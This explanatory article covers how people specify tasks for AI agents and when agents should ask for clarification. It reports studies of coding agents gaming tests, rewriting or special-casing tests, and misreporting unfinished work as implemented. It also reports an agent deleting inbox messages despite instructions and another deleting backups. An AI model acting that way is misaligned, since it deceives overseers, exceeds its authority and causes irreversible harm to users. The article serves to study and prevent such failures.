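Accurate tests can still lead an agent to work on the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs can call. Because a library does nothing visible by itself, the 222 tests of the table's behavior ran on a small demonstration program that was supposed to use it. The instructions called for reusable parts and ruled out "monolithic demos".

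In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests while working, and all but one run passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those twelve, the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration program, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One agent reported the work as implemented when it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library.

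Ma and colleagues exposed this by disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the library couldn't have been doing the resizing. In a Claude Opus 4.7 run with the same perfect score, 12 of the 29 failed. The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that people writing criteria would benefit from routinely breaking the thing they asked for to see whether the check fails.

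### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An agent could also avoid some of these failures by not taking the criterion literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the goal a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her scoring formula, or reward function, gives no sensible value for it. A robot that maximises the formula may drive through the lava.

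The method assumes that designers tend to choose goals that work well in the settings they have in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in those settings, and β is how good the designer is at choosing goals. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal once the robot has seen the stated one. Alice's settings contained no lava, so a goal that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot cannot tell from her formula which she meant.

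The manager's twelve-month rule is likewise stronger evidence about the cases she considered than about the rest. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to want wholesale buyers archived along with everyone else or to want them exempt. If she had only retail customers in mind, she would have written the same rule either way, so the probability stays at 50%. If she had been looking at a list full of wholesale buyers, she might have written a rule without exceptions 90% of the time if she wanted them archived and 10% of the time if she didn't. Her wording would then raise the probability that she wants them archived to 90%.

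Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best result under the worst plausible goal. On small simulated maps, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the formula literally. It did worse when it had to rely on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets. The method also needs candidate goals that include one close to the true goal.

This caution has a drawback, since the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A mailing agent that worked this way would leave all wholesale buyers alone, including those that had closed down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better. A later paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has the designer state a separate goal for each setting and combines these into an estimate of the true goal. Similarly,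 the manager might set separate cut-offs for retail and wholesale customers.

### When the tests contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what agents do when they can't satisfy both the request and the tests. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to conflict with the written description. "One-off" tasks changed one expected value, and "conflicting" tasks added a test that contradicted another. The instructions told agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

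On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted how often it had run and gave a different answer the second time.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped slightly.

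Changing the prompt's wording alone had less reliable effects. On short programming puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop if the tests were flawed. On the larger SWE-bench repairs, a similar change only reduced its cheating from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also hurt honest work. Making the tests read-only prevented edits to them but not the other forms of cheating.

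The exact rates are less certain than the size of the drop. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that ImpossibleBench also didn't record stopping as a separate outcome. An agent that flagged the problem and one that tried honestly and failed both counted as not cheating.

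Newer models still cheat, but at very different rates, so a principal can't assume that the next model will treat a flawed criterion as the last one did. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Four cheated on 28–30% of the tasks, and Fable 5 cheated on 18%. When the models could keep notes from ten earlier sessions in which updating an outdated test had been the right repair, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the tasks instead of 29%, while Fable 5 barely changed. On another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found rule violations in 73% of the apparent passes it compared for Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

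Some contradictions can be caught before work starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) has one model turn the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, then checks whether the specification and the tests agree. Such a comparison might find a conflict in the manager's criteria. She required every active customer on the list to stay on it, but a customer who opts out on Wednesday has to come off. An agent intent on passing her test would put that customer back. If the agent can report the conflict, she can correct the criterion before Friday's email goes out.

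## Writing the conditions under which the agent must ask

Reporting a conflict is only one reason for an agent to stop. The manager's brief already requires the agent to escalate if more than 5,000 customers match. To add other conditions, she has to decide which signs of trouble to name and work out whether the harness can detect them or only the model can.

An agent may disobey a condition even when it is written down. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Whether an agent obeys depends largely on how the harness enforces the condition, but the principal still has to choose a condition worth enforcing.

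### Signs that can trigger a question

| Condition | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The action spends money, sends or deletes something, or reads private data | Every such action, even if the agent is sure of it | Harm done in other ways, such as archiving the wrong people |
| Nobody can undo the action | Erased records, sent emails | Reversible mistakes that nobody notices in time |
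| An amount is outside the expected range | A misreading that affects far too many or too few customers | A misreading that affects about the right number |
| Instructions conflict | A ticket calling for the deletion of records that company policy protects | Conflicts with documents the agent hasn't read |
| The work has stopped advancing | Repeated failures, endless searching | A wrong approach that runs smoothly |
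| The agent is in doubt | Gaps that the principal didn't foresee | Gaps that the agent fills without noticing |

People who don't write software can easily understand the first condition, but they may not be able to tell from a tool's technical name whether it spends money or publishes something. Software therefore has to sort the tools by type of action. Yan's program does this by giving a language model each tool's name, description and expected inputs. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, its label for the main type of action matched the human annotators' label 90% of the time. In a simulation of rules that banned each type of action, it missed 14% of the tools the rules should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced that to 11%, but raised the share of tools stopped needlessly from 4% to 7%.

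The program also sorts tools by what they can do in general, without checking the particular command. A tool that runs any database command can archive a customer's record or delete it. Yan concludes that such sorting should support fixed technical limits, not replace them.

Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on timing. The manager can restore an archived customer, but a customer restored after Friday will have missed the campaign. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the agent can't also delete the backup, which the agent at PocketOS reportedly did. Reading someone's bank records changes nothing in any system, but it can't be undone, which is a good reason to list private data separately.

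A limit on an amount should apply to the whole task, because an agent that archives customers in batches of 1,000 would never exceed a limit of 5,000 per step. A minimum is useful too. If the manager expects about 3,000 matches and the agent finds 12, the agent may be looking at the test copy.

The manager can require an agent that isn't making progress to ask after a set number of failed attempts, or when it reaches a time limit or budget. This gives the agent a permitted alternative before it resorts to a shortcut. Coding agents took shortcuts when Zhong and colleagues gave them tests that contradicted the request.

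"Ask if you are unsure" covers the widest range of problems but is the least dependable of these conditions. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested hardly ever asked about a missing scope. Naming a particular doubt, such as "ask if more than one live database fits this description", gives the agent something specific to check.

Limiting what an agent can do avoids some risks without the agent having to ask. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper, discusses an agent that makes a mistaken purchase. The company running the agent could have required explicit approval for every action, but the user could also have chosen not to let the agent buy things.

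### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also write general guidance about asking, for cases where the principal has set no conditions. OpenAI publishes its guidance as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI has two principles for agents, one on the scope of their autonomy and one on the side effects of their actions. Both date from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

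The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires the agent and the user to share a clear understanding of the scope within which the agent may act. The scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause (including spending time or money) and the points at which it must pause for clarification or approval. A product can set the scope through its design, or the agent can propose one. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not exceed the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask for a wider one.

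OpenAI illustrates this with a user who wants a business trip to London and tells the model to "go ahead and book everything". The model first lists what it intends to book, adds a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to start. In an example closer to the mailing task, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

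When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. An agent should lean towards caution and minimise the expected harm that nobody could reverse. OpenAI names three situations in which it should generally seek confirmation before a potentially costly action:

- The instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants.
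- The user may have made a slip, such as leaving out the word "not".
- The instruction may have come from someone else, for example in text that the user pasted without reading it carefully.

The model can settle many other conflicts without asking. An instruction from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, and when two instructions have equal authority, the later one applies.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The October revision also added a part on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).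 In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a central role in training its Claude models. It generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, because rules do not cover every situation. It accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to check, and says clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe.

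Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering just one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Claude should look for the most plausible meaning and ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They say a model is annoying and less useful when it checks in or asks clarifying questions more often than a simple agentic task needs. They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked.

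Both companies warn against needless questions, and their guidance often leads to the same behaviour. Suppose the mailing agent notices that last week's import lost some opt-outs. Under OpenAI's guidance, repairing them would be outside the agreed scope, so the agent should tell the manager and ask for permission. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out other problems it notices during a task, but not necessarily to fix them.

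OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over what should happen before the work starts. OpenAI wants an explicit boundary, preferably in a structured record that software can check, and its model confirms the London plan even though the user has already said to go ahead. Anthropic relies more on Claude's reading of the request, and an extra confirmation could count as a fault if the task is simple. With OpenAI's approach, the principal can correct the boundary in advance and check the work against it afterwards. Anthropic's approach takes less of the principal's time but depends more on the model recognising an ambiguity. Anthropic's own reasoning about severe mistakes also favours a clear rule for deleting customer records. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the guidance describes.

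### What the law expects of human agents

Courts have long had to decide what brokers, employees and other human agents may infer from their instructions. The American Law Institute, which condenses US case law into rules, set out the test in section 2.02 of its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct specify or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The test relies on the agent's reasonable understanding of the instructions and objectives when deciding how to act.

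An interpretation is reasonable if it reflects a meaning that the agent knows the principal gives the words. If the agent knows of no such meaning, an interpretation is reasonable if a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words that way in context. The context includes any circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty to act loyally for the principal.

If an employee knows that the manager uses "inactive" for people who don't open their emails, the employee can't rely on a different meaning, however common. Otherwise, the employee may act on another reasonable reading, and still has authority even if the manager meant something else. So the principal bears part of the risk of an unclear instruction. But a reading that was reasonable on Monday may no longer be reasonable on Wednesday if the employee has since learned of a second live database.

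Section 2.02's test of reasonableness can require an agent to ask, although the section doesn't list when an agent must do so. If one of two plausible readings would erase the opt-out records and the manager can be reached by phone, an employee would have trouble defending a guess as reasonable. The test is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and Anthropic's guidance resembles it. OpenAI's agreed scope is more like a contract for a particular job, and the company compares it to a consultant's scope of work.

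The comparison with human agents is limited because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The threat of dismissal or a compensation claim can't make an AI agent more careful, so the manager has more reason to state her conditions in advance.

### When people write their own permission rules

Principals can turn their conditions into standing rules, which set "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for a whole class of actions. Yan tested whether such rules protect people against overreach, meaning actions outside the task or authority they gave the agent.

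In August 2026, 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading recent bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

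Each participant used one of three permission designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, 44 people used a system in which a model had already reviewed the actions, letting eight run automatically and sending ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people wrote four rules before the day began, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically. Yan assigned the actions to categories by hand, so sorting errors couldn't affect the comparison.

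| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants let most required actions through in all three designs. Writing rules led to fewer prompts than approving everything, but it didn't reliably save time over a day this short.

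The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

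An "ask" rule postpones the choice between "allow" and "never" until the agent is about to act. To prevent the action, the person then has to refuse a specific proposal that may sound useful. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never take an overreach action, but their "ask" rule later triggered a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

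Participants preferred "ask" partly because the rules were broad. A rule about spending had to cover both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had requested. A "never" rule would have blocked the ride, and such rules did block 11 required actions in the experiment. But in the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would not have interfered with the assigned tasks. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only ten chose "never". Keeping the choice open was understandable, because they didn't know what would come up that day.

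People who had written rules approved 67% of the prompts they saw about overreach, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. The reason is unclear. Those with rules may have felt that writing them had already taken care of some of the checking, but the experiment didn't test this. The two groups also saw different prompts, since people with firm "never" rules saw none for the categories those rules covered. Approval fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, because the group with more prompts approved less.

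Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan defined overreach relative to the assigned task, but a person may welcome an extra action. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, whichever design they used. It is harder to believe that people with their own rules welcomed the reading of private messages, which they approved in 17 of 23 prompts.

The simulated day had no real consequences, and people might guard their own money and messages more carefully. Yan compared complete designs that differed in when people decided, how much each decision covered and who made it, so the results don't isolate the effect of letting users write the rules. The four categories were broad, and narrower ones might have produced fewer "ask" rules. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing participants later and without random assignment, but the gaps were slightly larger in the original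 randomised sample, at 25 and 19 points.

Participants reported feeling about equally in control in all three designs, so someone with weak rules may not notice that anything is wrong. Yan suggests that permission screens could show which actions an "ask" rule would send back to the user, and how often. After repeated decisions, the screens could also offer narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to one familiar recipient but still requires approval for new ones.

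### A short set for the mailing database

The manager should reserve "ask" for decisions that depend on something she can't know yet. She already knows that she doesn't want any records deleted, so "ask before deleting" would only give her a chance to approve a deletion by mistake. She doesn't know how many customers will match, or whether the agent will find a second database. Her conditions might read:

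> You may read the mailing and purchase records, list the customers who match, and archive them in the live database without asking.
>
> Never delete a record, change an opt-out or email a customer.
>
> Stop and ask me if:
>
> - fewer than 1,000 or more than 5,000 customers match in total;
> - more than one live database fits my description;
> - this brief conflicts with company policy;
> - the same step fails three times;
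> - two readings of this brief would give different results for more than 50 customers.
>
> If I haven't answered by Thursday at noon, archive nobody and send me the list.

The last of the five conditions replaces "ask if you are unsure" with an instruction to compare the results of different readings, which the agent can do by running two searches. If counting refunded purchases changes the result for eight customers, the agent can choose a reading and mention it in its report. If it changes the result for 900, the manager needs to decide.

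The final instruction covers the hours when nobody can answer. Doing nothing is safe here because, at worst, some uninterested people receive one more email. If the task were to remove people who had opted out, stopping without an answer would leave them on Friday's list. The manager would then need to name a colleague who could answer, or have the agent hold the campaign until someone did.

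## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

The manager's conditions cover the doubts she could foresee. When the agent has a doubt they don't cover, it has to decide for itself whether to guess or ask, and a short calculation can help.

### The ask-or-guess formula

Suppose the agent's best guess about a request is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs the principal an amount L, and a question costs her an amount c, which includes the interruption and any delay. Assume for now that her answer always settles the matter. Guessing then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while asking costs c every time. The agent should ask when

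(1 − p)L > c

Rearranging this gives the confidence the agent needs to proceed without asking, which is 1 − c/L.

In the original request to "remove inactive customers", the agent is 80% sure that "inactive" means no purchase and no opened email in twelve months. Asking would take ten minutes of the manager's time. If the agent archives the wrong people, she needs 20 minutes to restore them. If it deletes them permanently, her staff need about 500 minutes to rebuild the records from other sources.

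| | Archive | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the guess is wrong (L) | 20 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Expected loss from guessing, (1 − p)L | 4 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Cost of asking (c) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Confidence needed to proceed, 1 − c/L | 50% | 98% |
| Better choice | Proceed and report the assumption | Ask |

The agent is equally confident about archiving and deleting, so a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" can't give the right result for both. At 80% confidence the agent would ask needlessly before archiving, and at 95% it would delete without asking.

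The agent can sometimes reduce L instead of asking. If "remove" allows either action, the agent can archive and doesn't need to ask about "inactive". The 20-minute figure assumes that the manager reads the agent's report before Friday's email goes out.

### Earlier versions of the rule

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived a similar rule for programs that classify patterns, such as one that reads handwritten characters and can leave doubtful ones to a person. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the cost-based version, in which the program should abstain when the expected loss from its best classification exceeds the cost of abstaining. If all errors are equally bad, this rule is the same as the ask-or-guess formula.

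Horvitz also had to allow for the possibility that a LookOut user reading a message might not want to schedule anything, so LookOut needed two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting.

Suppose a correct appointment saves the user 40 seconds, an unwanted one wastes 50, and a question takes 10. LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 80%, and fill in the appointment if it is above 80%. The upper threshold is 1 − 10/50, as in the formula. The lower one is 10/40, because below that the question takes more time than the appointment is expected to save.

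### Unreliable answers and multiple gaps

People sometimes misread a question or answer it carelessly. If the agent still ends up with the wrong reading with probability e after asking, the expected cost of asking is c + eL, and the condition becomes

(1 − p − e)L > c

If e is 5%, asking before the permanent deletion prevents an expected loss of 75 minutes, down from 100 when e is zero. If e is 19%, asking prevents an expected loss of only five minutes, which is less than the ten minutes it takes of the manager's time.

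An approval prompt can be worthwhile even if the person answering is fairly careless. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the overreach. If the manager missed wrong proposals at that rate and never refused a right one, e would be 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. The prompt would still prevent 60 minutes of expected loss.

An agent that evaluates its questions one at a time can also miss that they are worth asking together. If a task has five independent gaps and the agent guesses each with 90% confidence, the chance that all five guesses are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Suppose any wrong guess spoils the task and wastes 80 minutes of the manager's time. Asking about one gap and guessing the other four raises the chance of success only to 66%. That prevents about five minutes of expected loss, so no single question is worth asking if it takes ten minutes of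 the manager's time. But one message that settled all five gaps would prevent about 33 minutes of expected loss, and the manager might need only 20 minutes to answer it.

The 59% figure depends on the gaps being independent. If one misunderstanding would make all five guesses wrong, the chance that all are right is higher.

Trials by Pu and colleagues support the idea that asking becomes more valuable as more details are missing. On one set of tool-use tasks with one detail missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 61% of tasks without asking, and letting it ask a simulated user added 13 percentage points. With two details missing, it succeeded on 39%, and asking added 42 points. All five models in the trials gained more from asking when two details were missing, although for one the difference was under a point.

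### The value of information

A more general version of the formula, from decision theory, also covers partial answers and choices among many actions. The value of information is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected result of the best action now. The agent should ask if this value exceeds the cost of the question. When the answer is always right and a wrong guess always loses L, the value is (1 − p)L.

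A question isn't worth asking if no answer would change what the agent does, however unsure the agent is. For example, if none of the matching customers has ever had a refund, the agent doesn't need to ask whether refunded purchases count.

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, regardless of what depends on the answer. Suppose the agent thinks the manager is equally likely to want its report as a spreadsheet or as a document, and a wrong choice would waste two minutes of her time. It is also 95% sure that the opt-out records are backed up elsewhere, but if they aren't, an irreversible step would waste 500 minutes. The format question yields one bit of information and the backup question about 0.29 bits. But the format question prevents only one minute of expected loss, while the backup question prevents 25. If each question takes ten minutes, only the backup question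 is worth asking.

Information gain can still be useful for choosing questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model that writes clarifying questions for other agents. Agents with the model had a 3.7% higher task success rate than agents without it, and took 0.3 more steps on average.

### Tests with language models

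Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate the value of asking a question as they worked. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. The program then calculates how much the answer would improve the expected result of the best action, subtracts the cost of the question, and asks the question with the highest net value. It stops asking when no question is worth its cost.

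One test was a guessing game in which the correct animal earned one point and the correct medical diagnosis earned ten. For comparison, the researchers tuned agents that asked until they reached a set confidence or had asked a set number of questions. As the cost per question rose from 0.01 to 0.10 points, the best confidence threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 90% to 50%. The formula predicts such a fall, which is why a threshold tuned for one situation works badly in another.

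Across all tests, value of information matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing game, its largest advantage was 1.36 points, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. It did worse with larger penalties, trailing the best alternative by 0.90 points at 0.10 and scoring −0.96 at 0.20, where asking nothing would have scored zero. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking, so the model was probably overestimating what its questions would achieve.

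Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a similar system called REVOIR. In one test, it planned cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions in this setting, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

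In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR using GPT-5.4-mini was about as accurate as two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty. Those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The second test also had a version in which the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. In runs with a small Llama model, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections only for REVOIR. The formula explains why acting first can be better. If correcting a mistake takes the user no more effort than answering a question, L is no larger than c, so (1 − p)L can't exceed c. The agent should then act and let the user correct any mistake.

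General reasoning ability did not produce the same behaviour. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low, and its accuracy improved little. They think the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

Both studies used simulated users, who don't get tired or annoyed. Both systems also evaluate only the next question, so they could miss the benefit of filling five small gaps together.

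### The off-switch game

The formula also gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to let it proceed or switch the robot off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly how good or bad the action would be for her.

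Suppose there is an 80% chance that the action would benefit her by 50 and a 20% chance that it would harm her by 100. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100, or 20, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, a person who always judges correctly will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40. That is 20 more than acting at once, which is again (1 − p)L, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether its guess was right.

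Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person judges correctly. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, but has no benefit if the robot is certain. The game includes no penalty for using the person's time, so an agent that incurs a penalty c for each decision would wait less often.

The result weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In the numerical example, if the person makes the wrong decision more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, an error rate of 2% is enough to remove the advantage of waiting. These figures assume that people err equally often whatever the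 stakes. In the paper's own model, people err less when more depends on the decision, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of error.

A confident robot might therefore override a person who is right. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot is less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

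The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, but an agent that has just searched 40,000 customer records knows much that the manager doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that more communication never reduces the two sides' expected benefit when both play optimally. But limited communication can make the machine defer less often, so an agent that works well with its principal won't necessarily ask for her decision more.

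### Disobeying a mistaken order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that receives an order at every step and learns what the person wants from these orders. They proved that always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of the person's preferences can do better by sometimes disobeying.

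But models of people are rarely accurate. In simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Including irrelevant considerations in the model did less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that simply followed orders.

Suppose the mailing agent's model of the manager includes only the response rate to Friday's campaign. If she tells it to keep a wholesale buyer who never opens emails, her instruction looks like a mistake, because the model leaves out the large purchase the buyer makes every other year. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot begin by obeying every instruction while checking how often its model would have led it to do the same thing. If the model would often have led it to do something else, the model is probably missing something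 and the robot should keep obeying. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

### Asking a mentor about irreversible actions

An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try something it can't undo. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent could avoid this by consulting a mentor, who shows it what she would do in the current situation. They wanted the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

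"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of questions falls towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor it asks would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others, so an agent that asks rarely has to guess in most of them.

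The result is better if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, and asks when the current situation differs too much from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the period gets longer, both the rate of questions and the added risk of catastrophe approach zero. The mailing agent, for instance, would ask about its first few wholesale buyers and then handle similar ones alone.

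The agent can use this method without knowing p or L. The method instead assumes local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a very similar one. The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well. Over a long period, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, even though some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent after them.

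The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall very slowly, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed upper limit on that share shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the total number of steps. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. This is a worst-case limit, so a real agent might learn faster. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of past decisions would help considerably, but they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

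### Getting the numbers right

The formula's result depends on how accurate the estimates of p, L and c are. An agent's confidence is calibrated when, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases in which it reports 80% confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate. Inaccurate probabilities matter most when L is large. An agent that reports 99% confidence before a permanent deletion calculates an expected loss of five minutes and goes ahead. If it is right only 90% of the time in such cases, the true expected loss is 50 minutes and it should have asked.

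In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the models' confidence was reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much. Developers can estimate p in several ways, but an estimate that is accurate in easy cases may be inaccurate in the most important ones.

The agent often doesn't know L either, but it may not need an exact figure. If it is 80% confident and asking would take ten minutes, it only has to judge whether a mistake would do more harm than losing 50 minutes (10 ÷ 0.2). That is easy for a misplaced file but harder for a lost opt-out record, which may cause no trouble or lead to a complaint to a regulator. The manager can judge such losses better, and she can do so in advance. If she requires the agent to always ask before a certain action, she is treating L as so large that no realistic level of confidence would justify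 guessing. The burden of asking isn't fixed either, since the tenth question of the day may bother her more than the first.

Better estimates don't help with a gap the agent hasn't noticed. If it never discovers the second live database, it treats its choice of database as certain, calculates an expected loss of zero and doesn't ask, however large L is. REVOIR has the same weakness, because in its test on factual questions it considered only five possible meanings at a time, all proposed by its own language model. Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs only by assuming that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which they compare to an unsolved detection problem. Permission rules in the harness still help here because they don't depend on p.

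## Testing whether an agent notices that information is missing

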